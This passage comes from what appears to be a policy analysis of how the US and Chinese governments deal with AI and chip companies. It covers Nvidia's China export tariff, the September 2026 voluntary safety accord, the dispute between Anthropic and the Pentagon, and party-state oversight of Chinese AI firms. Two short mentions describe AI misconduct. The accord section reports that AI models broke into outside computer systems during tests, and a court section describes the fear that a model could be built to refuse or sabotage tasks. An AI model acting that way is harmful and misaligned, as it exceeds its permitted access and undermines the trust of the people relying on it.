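Nvidia's sales to China are the clearest example of these exchanges. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits, although Huang had dined at Trump's Florida club that month. Becher (2025) reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself three months later. In August Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15. The government received little money, because officials never published a rule for collecting it and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

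Trump announced a larger deal in December 2025. Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and the government would take 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out the conditions for a licence. The seller must show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Conditional Nvidia H200 Sales to China* adds that China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, and that Nvidia still couldn't sell its newer generations of chips there.

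The testing requirement also lets the government collect its money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and without the requirement they could go straight to China. Because the testing laboratory must be American, the chips enter the United States first, where customs charges a 25 percent import tariff. Chips for American data centres, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt. Several industry executives said the tariff was meant to protect the arrangement from legal challenge (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026, *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*).

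The chip tariff may not survive a court challenge. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, identifies three legal problems. First, the tariff rests on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, but this tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country and falls mainly on chips passing through. The briefing suggests that the government might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows imposing tariffs to adjust imports. Second, the 2018 law on export controls forbids any fee in connection with a licence application, though no court has decided how broadly that ban applies. Third, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

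The government can defend the tariff on several grounds. When the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that a different emergency law gave Trump no power to impose tariffs, it observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. A chip made in the United States and exported to China would not be subject to the tariff, which makes the tariff look less like an export tax. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on trade and security.

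A court may never rule on the tariff, because Nvidia, which pays it, does not want to sue. If Nvidia won, it would recover the tariff but probably lose the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records.

Nvidia got good terms. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, has been around 75 percent across the whole business. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make, so Nvidia gains from any deal in which the government takes less than $75. If the government takes $25, Nvidia keeps two-thirds of the profit. The gain is smaller if Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere, but a president determined to squeeze the company could have demanded much more. Nvidia publicly applauded the decision, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia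 chips* (2026).

For months Nvidia shipped hardly any H200s to China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible, and that officials in both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, which would have brought the government up to $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

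The deal may have depended on Huang, since Reuters says that it followed months of his lobbying and it stopped five days after he left. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before Kress spoke, and that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on export controls. Either development could also explain the halt. A licence that officials review case by case is a favour they can withdraw at any time, and Nvidia left the sales out of its forecast, as Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

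### The accord of 29 September 2026

The other large bargain concerned safety rules for the whole industry. By September 2026, AI models from several companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and some AI leaders were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the heads of the leading companies at the White House. Six of them signed an accord with Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI.

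*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four steps. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

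The accord contains no penalties, deadlines or required standard for the auditors, and it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its word might conceivably face a claim that it had misled customers or investors, but the accord does not make anyone responsible for bringing one. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

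The fourth step is also weaker at Meta and xAI than at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Zuckerberg and Musk can vote out the directors who are supposed to check them. A director with no other job at the company can count as independent but still owe the seat to the founder.

On the same day, senators considered a much stricter alternative. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department:

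| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Enforceable standards |
| Testing before release | Each company, with an auditor it chooses | Government access at least 45 days before release |
| Reporting incidents | To the company's own board | To the government within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent security threat |
| Fate | Six companies signed | One senator blocked it |

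Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which skips debate but lets any senator block a bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, preferred a role for independent judges, and wanted federal rules to deal with state laws too. The bill didn't yet have a number, so it had little chance of passing that day anyway.

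The accord looks like capture, but nothing public shows that it changed a vote. The companies avoided binding rules, and their leaders had drafted the principles themselves, by Zuckerberg's account in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But Cruz objected before the White House released the accord, and he and Trump had opposed heavy AI regulation for years. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that separate bipartisan talks had also already stalled, so the accord gave Republicans a better excuse for doing nothing.

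The companies didn't all want the same thing either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", with Sacks, who treated it as an achievement. By signing, Anthropic helped Trump present self-regulation as enough, although Amodei, its chief executive, had been asking for more. Refusing would have left Anthropic the only leading company outside an agreement with a president who already disliked it.

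Acemoglu's model of owners who shut out newcomers is a further reason for caution. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials met the leading AI companies in August to settle how the government would handle frontier models. The results stayed private, which annoyed smaller labs. A company that doesn't know the rules can't easily prepare for them, even if nobody meant to keep it out.

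On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", with the intelligence chief Jay Clayton in charge. Another, Scott Kupor, had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no legal authority.

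### Musk as donor, official, opponent and partner

Musk's relations with Trump have changed more than any other AI leader's, which makes him the best test of how much personal favour matters. He spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and spending. In June he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill and claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. In July Musk announced a new political party, which came to nothing. They had reconciled by November, and in September 2026 Musk stood beside Trump outside the White House after the AI meeting.

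If favour decided everything, the government's treatment of Musk's companies should have followed these changes. Only some of it did:

| Period | What followed the relationship | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Official, January–May 2025 | Musk's choice to run NASA, Jared Isaacman, was Trump's nominee | Republicans in Congress moved to end the tax credit for electric cars |
| Opponent, June–August 2025 | Isaacman was out, and Trump threatened the contracts | SpaceX kept its contracts, and xAI won one from the Pentagon |
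| Partner, from November 2025 | Trump nominated Isaacman again | The tax credit did not return |

Isaacman's case is ambiguous, because Trump withdrew the nomination a few days before the public quarrel, citing Isaacman's past associations, and the withdrawal may have helped cause the break. SpaceX's contracts are better evidence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed them and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them. At the time, SpaceX had the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the space station.

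Investors still took the threat seriously. On 5 June 2025, the worst day of the quarrel, Tesla's shares fell 14 percent, cutting the company's value by about $150 billion. This is Fisman's method applied to a single day, though falling sales and concerns about a tax credit could also have contributed to the drop. The shares recovered most of the loss within a week, presumably because investors decided that Trump would not or could not carry out his threats.

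Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties and went to prison. Musk attacked the president and tried to start a party, yet a year later his lead as the world's richest man had grown. He fared better partly because of American courts and partly because the government needs his rockets. His experience is less reassuring for founders whose products have close substitutes, because a president can punish them without losing a service the government depends on.

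### Capture, tribute or industrial policy

The idea that the industry has captured the government fits the order against state laws, the accord, and the jobs for Sacks and Kupor, but it fits badly with much of the rest. A captured government would not have stopped Nvidia's H20 sales, taken a tenth of Intel, or introduced a $100,000 fee in September 2025 for new skilled-worker visas, which technology companies rely on. Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit in January 2025, but three months later his administration still took it to trial in an antitrust case that could have broken it up. Meta won that case in court.

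Others see the payments as tribute to a president who can hurt any company he chooses. That explains the Intel deal, the lawsuit settlements and the ballroom donations, and why so many executives praise him in public. But it doesn't explain why Trump let Nvidia keep most of the profit on its Chinese sales, or why he gave the whole industry light regulation, including companies that had paid him nothing. The personal gifts are also tiny for companies this size, since a $1 million inauguration donation is less than Meta earns in ten minutes.

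The administration says it is pursuing ordinary industrial policy to beat China. Such a policy would include permits for data centres, chip deals with the Gulf and money for Intel, and earlier presidents also subsidised strategic industries. But competition with China does not explain the ballroom, and it makes selling the H200 to China harder to defend. Officials argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it is not a security reason for the Treasury to take 25 percent of the chips' value, and if the chips would be dangerous in Chinese data centres, the payment does not make them safer.

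The AI industry mostly got what it wanted from the White House on industry-wide rules, such as regulation and permits, and there is little sign that any one payment bought this. The documented payments mostly involve licences, grants and lawsuits, where Trump or his officials could say yes or no to a named company. A company can benefit from the general rules while still paying over its own case. Nvidia, for example, signed a safety accord that requires almost nothing of it while it was paying a tariff that may be illegal.

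### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They will have little power to pass AI laws over Trump's objection, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. But they will decide which bills get a vote, and Cruz will no longer chair his committee. Warner's bill could then get hearings and a recorded vote, and if it passed, Trump would have to sign it or publicly veto a safety bill. Some Republicans might support it, since Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory model testing the day the accord was announced.

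The committees can also demand documents. The Commerce Department's report justifying the chip tariff was still unpublished in March 2026, and several ballroom donors have never disclosed how much they gave. Subpoenas for the report, donation records, or officials' messages about the Gulf deals could document some of the plausible bargains or show that they were coincidences. The administration can resist in court for months, but a company considering a gift now has to consider that it may have to explain it at a hearing.

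The Congressional Research Service expects Congress's response on chip exports to matter more than the courts', because perhaps nobody with the right to sue will want to. H.R. 6875, a bill in the outgoing Congress, would have required lawmakers to approve each licence for advanced chips to China. Democrats would have to reintroduce it, and Trump would probably veto it unless they attached it to something he needed, such as the annual defence bill.

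The election most affects the industry's hopes for national rules. Trump's order against state laws, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force rest on his authority alone, and the next president can discard them in January 2029. Only Congress can override state laws for good, and the companies now need Democratic votes to do that. Democrats are likely to ask for mandatory testing in return.

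## What the American state and AI firms can withhold from each other

Nvidia paid a tariff on its sales to China because it needed export licences that only the government could give. The government also relies on companies for services such as satellite links for troops and AI models for intelligence analysts. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic each refused the other something valuable, and their dispute is the best evidence so far of how much power each side has.

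### Dependence and substitutes

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one side's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it. A company's leverage over a government is what the government would lose if the company stopped cooperating, minus what a substitute would provide. The government's leverage over the company works the same way.

Suppose an AI model is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon, and the best rival model is worth $480 million. Switching would leave the Pentagon only $20 million a year worse off, so the first supplier has little leverage in the long run. But if switching takes six months and the supplier leaves at once, the Pentagon loses $250 million in the meantime. The supplier therefore has the most leverage before the Pentagon starts preparing to switch.

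Suppose a supplier earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and could earn $90 million by selling the same computing power to somebody else. Losing the contract would cost it only $10 million a year. The Pentagon has much more leverage if it can also frighten away the supplier's other customers.

### What the government can withhold or impose

| Action | Legal basis | Main check |
|---|---|---|
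| Cancel a contract | Procurement rules that let agencies end contracts for convenience | Payment for work done, and a constitutional ban on retaliating for speech |
| Refuse a security clearance | Executive orders and the rules of the National Industrial Security Program | Internal appeals, since courts rarely review the merits |
| Designate a supply-chain risk | Procurement laws of 2010 and 2018 | Written findings, notice to Congress and court review |
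| Refuse an export licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Mostly Congress, since court review is very limited |
| Delay permits for land or power | State and local law, plus federal law for federal land and the interstate grid | Court review, and other states that want the investment |
| Bring an antitrust case | Sherman Act of 1890 and Clayton Act of 1914 | The government must prove its case in court |
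| Compel production in an emergency | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Court review, and Congress must periodically renew the act |

A threat works best when it takes effect quickly and a court is unlikely to stop it. Threats to withhold clearances or export licences meet both conditions. An antitrust suit is a weaker threat because it is slow and can fail in court. The government sued Meta in 2020 and lost almost five years later, though a long case is still expensive and distracting for a company.

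The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company fill the government's orders before those of other customers, but courts haven't settled whether he could use it to make an AI company drop its terms of use. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it, whereas a president using the act could cite a law.

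### What companies can withhold

| Service | Main suppliers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and satellite communications | SpaceX | Few, and none on the same scale |
| AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Several, but switching takes months |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Several, but moving data and software is slow |
| Expertise | The companies' engineers and researchers | Other companies' staff, except for the newest models |

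A company's refusal to supply something changes little if a competitor will supply it. In 2018 Google's employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

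### Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

SpaceX has fewer substitutes than any company that only makes models. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide sea drones to the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk refused to provide coverage there, and later said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched the coverage off, but corrected the account after Musk said it had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

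Even by Musk's own account, he decided, as the owner of one company, whether an army at war could carry out an operation. Ukraine had no other network to use. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's service under a contract, which presumably made it harder for Musk to cut it off on his own.

A government can also use a company's leverage for its own ends. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink to press it into a minerals deal. Musk said this was false.

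The most recent dispute concerns Iran. On 28 November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Iran had used Starlink in attacks on American forces after the United States and Israel struck the country. The Times of Israel's *Iran reportedly used Elon Musk's Starlink system in attacks on US forces* relays the *Post*'s account that Musk was enraged to learn of two unauthorised uses, which his team linked to Iran's efforts. He was reportedly also angry that the American military was flying drones with Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, while paying for a cheaper plan meant for ground use.

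SpaceX called the report that Iran's military used Starlink "patently false", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Musk's SpaceX denies report that Iranian military used Starlink internet*. Unspinly's *SpaceX pushes back on reports that Iran used Starlink to attack US* adds that the company said it had no evidence of such use and that the Pentagon also denied the report. But Trump, when asked, said it was possible, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX denied Iran used Starlink to attack the U.S*.

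The *Post* relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know who is right. Rogelberg also notes that the Trump administration reportedly smuggled 6,000 Starlink terminals into Iran earlier in the year to help protesters. Iran's military could have captured some of them, but that doesn't show it used them in an attack. If the report is true, SpaceX has less control over its network than the Ukrainian case suggests, because it can't always tell who is holding a terminal. The alleged quarrel over drones would be more ordinary, since a supplier without close competitors can demand a higher price, even during a war.

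### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that they have 120 days, which gives them until late January 2027, to study topics from underground warfare to the space between the Earth and the Moon. Geo News' *Elon Musk to co-lead Trump's Pentagon study on future warfare* (2026) calls the job an official advisory role.

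*Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) treats Meridian as Musk's return to advising the administration. The dependence on SpaceX that protected his contracts during his quarrel with Trump is probably one reason the Pentagon wants his advice now. Another is that he knows a great deal about rockets and satellites.

The role could give Musk influence over what the Pentagon buys. SpaceX sells launches, satellite communications and, through xAI, AI models, and Luckey's company sells autonomous weapons. A study can't award contracts, but it can recommend that the Pentagon buy more of what the study's leaders make. Whether this amounts to capture will depend on whether the recommendations favour their companies and the Pentagon follows them.

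Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk to Co-Lead US Project on Future of Warfare* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, supervises the project. Michael had also written the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify excluding Anthropic.

### The terms Anthropic would not drop

The fullest public record of that dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon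 gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

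The Pentagon held that the government, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. This complaint is reasonable, because nobody wants to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

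Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

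Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

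Hegseth's announcement was a far greater threat to Anthropic than losing its contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than a quarter of 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in 2026. But Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut off that supply. The formal letter that followed on 4 March excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems.

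The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as an unacceptable threat to national security. The six-month phase-out is also easier to explain by the Pentagon's dependence on Claude than by security concerns. The Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately, so it needed Anthropic to keep supplying it even while calling the company dangerous.

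### What rival companies did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Sam Altman had said that he shared Anthropic's objections to both uses, and OpenAI said its contract ruled them out through existing law and technical safeguards. It also opposed the designation of Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording about surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He also attributed the Pentagon's hostility partly to Anthropic's support for regulation and its failure to support Trump.

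OpenAI's agreement reduced the Pentagon's need to compromise, whatever OpenAI intended. Guriev and Sonin's model predicts such behaviour, since each owner can gain when another is in trouble. But Anthropic still had some support from the industry. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the appeal in Washington, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting personally. No rival developer of frontier models filed one there in its own name. A trade association's brief lets a company support a competitor without openly opposing the president.

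By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael put the share at 90 percent. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish within weeks. Anthropic had lost almost all the leverage that the cost of switching had given it.

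### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and a different court reviewed its use of each. Lin's case covered the 2010 procurement law and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, covered a similar law from 2018.

| 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the orders and the designation under the 2010 law |
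| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The defence secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. In August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

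In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or alter a model once the Pentagon is using it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that the company was entitled to a hearing before the government acted.

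The D.C. Circuit judged the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

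This fear concerns future versions of Claude, so it doesn't depend on the abandoned claim about secret access. Tests could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case for the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But any AI company could train a model to refuse a task, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. A supplier planning sabotage would have had more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

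The ruling could affect other companies. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their interpretation of the law when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

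On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin has ruled the wider boycott illegal.

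### Did the punishment work?

Discipline means making an owner comply, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic without getting it to change its terms on the two prohibitions. But the Pentagon did find other suppliers, and any company negotiating with it now knows how it might be punished for refusing. The dispute may also have made Anthropic reluctant to refuse Trump again when he wanted its signature on the September safety accord.

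The courts protected Anthropic, but not completely. Lin blocked the most dangerous measures within four weeks, whereas Khodorkovsky never found a Russian court that would protect Yukos. But no court could restore the Pentagon's business, and Lin (2026) said in her March order that the Pentagon remained free to use other AI providers. After her August ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law still stood, so he was not defying the court.

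The dispute had no visible effect on Anthropic's growth. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but its revenue grew thirteenfold. Investors valued it at $380 billion two weeks before the ban and at over $900 billion in May and June, while the Pentagon still excluded it. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but the ban also brought it publicity, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

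Investors still had reason to worry about what the president might do next. Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in the headline of their report on Anthropic's October share filing, alongside founder control and giant losses. People who bought the shares in November knew about the dispute and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and evidently considered the risk worth taking.

Anthropic also regained some leverage by building a better model. In April it began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it that month, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyers argued in May that Anthropic was too unreliable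 to supply the military while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. The Pentagon could replace its existing Claude models with a competitor's, but for a few months nobody could offer a close substitute for Mythos.

A lack of substitutes protects a company, but it can also make the company's owner too powerful. Anthropic's refusal did not stop an elected government from doing anything lawful, because the government could buy from OpenAI. A refusal by SpaceX, however, could stop a military operation, as it did in Crimea. Anthropic could refuse because almost all its revenue came from other customers. A start-up that relied on the Pentagon for half its sales would probably have accepted the clause before any judge could help it.

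## Chinese frontier AI founders under party-state oversight since 2023

Anthropic refused its government's terms, won in one court and kept growing, but Chinese technology founders remember what happened to Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation. Ten days later, officials halted the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was about to raise over $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. In the campaign against platform companies that followed, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned most for-profit school tutoring. China's big technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Ma spent long periods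 abroad and gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, describes a years-long chill in Chinese technology that two AI companies, DeepSeek and Manus, helped to end.

### Party-state capitalism

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai see the campaign as part of a longer shift from state capitalism to party-state capitalism, which they describe in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022). Under state capitalism, a government uses state companies and cheap credit mainly to promote growth. Under party-state capitalism, the Communist Party's hold on power comes first. The party builds organisations inside private companies, state and private money mix until they are hard to tell apart, and owners have to show political loyalty.

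Pearson and her colleagues also describe a spiral in which foreign governments can no longer tell a private Chinese company from an arm of the state, so they restrict all Chinese companies. Beijing sees the restrictions as a threat and tightens its control, which makes the foreign governments more suspicious. This explains well why officials would punish a successful company at great cost to the economy, but less well why they later stop.

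Rithmire's book *Precarious Ties* (2023) compares China with Malaysia and Suharto's Indonesia, and asks how far owners and rulers trust each other. In what she calls mutual alignment, both sides expect to profit from growth and mostly keep their commitments. In mutual endangerment, they make corrupt deals, and either side could ruin the other by revealing them. Owners who don't expect to keep their property then borrow as much as they can and move the money abroad. One of her Chinese examples is Anbang, an insurer that spent billions on foreign hotels. The state seized it in 2018, and a court sentenced its chairman to 18 years in prison.

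No public evidence suggests that AI founders hold secrets of this kind, although such secrets would not be public. It is easier to observe what they do with their money. In June 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, put about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of his own money into the company. Two founders of Manus had moved much of their personal wealth to Singapore, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). Rithmire's reasoning implies that Liang trusts Beijing more than they did. But he also invested to keep control of DeepSeek, and Chinese capital controls would have made it hard to move that much money abroad.

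### Rules for models

Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator. For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

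Zhipu and MiniMax, two leading start-ups, were in the first group to pass, in August 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials had made ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot take part in reviews of their models' answers. An employee at one AI company said the company failed the first time and was not told clearly why. A regulator that can delay a product for months without explanation has a lot of power over a start-up. But officials had registered 346 services by March 2025, so the rules have not worked like the barriers in Acemoglu's model, where existing owners keep newcomers out.

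### The party and the state inside the company

Communist Party rules call for a party cell in any workplace with at least three members, and company law obliges private firms to accommodate it. Cells mostly organise study sessions and volunteering, but they can also pass on instructions and report problems. In 2018, when regulators closed a joke app owned by ByteDance, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, promised to strengthen its party work, and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. It is hard to say whether the cells at the newer AI companies affect any decision, because their records aren't published.

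The state has a more formal position where it owns what officials call special management shares. A state fund buys around 1 percent of a company and receives rights that an ordinary investor with the same stake wouldn't get. In 2021 a firm backed by the cyberspace regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Counting board seats as votes, the state's control wedge there is about 33, which is larger than the one Anthropic's founders will have after giving away 80 percent of their shares. The other two directors can outvote the state's director, but they know he works for the state. A similar state entity bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

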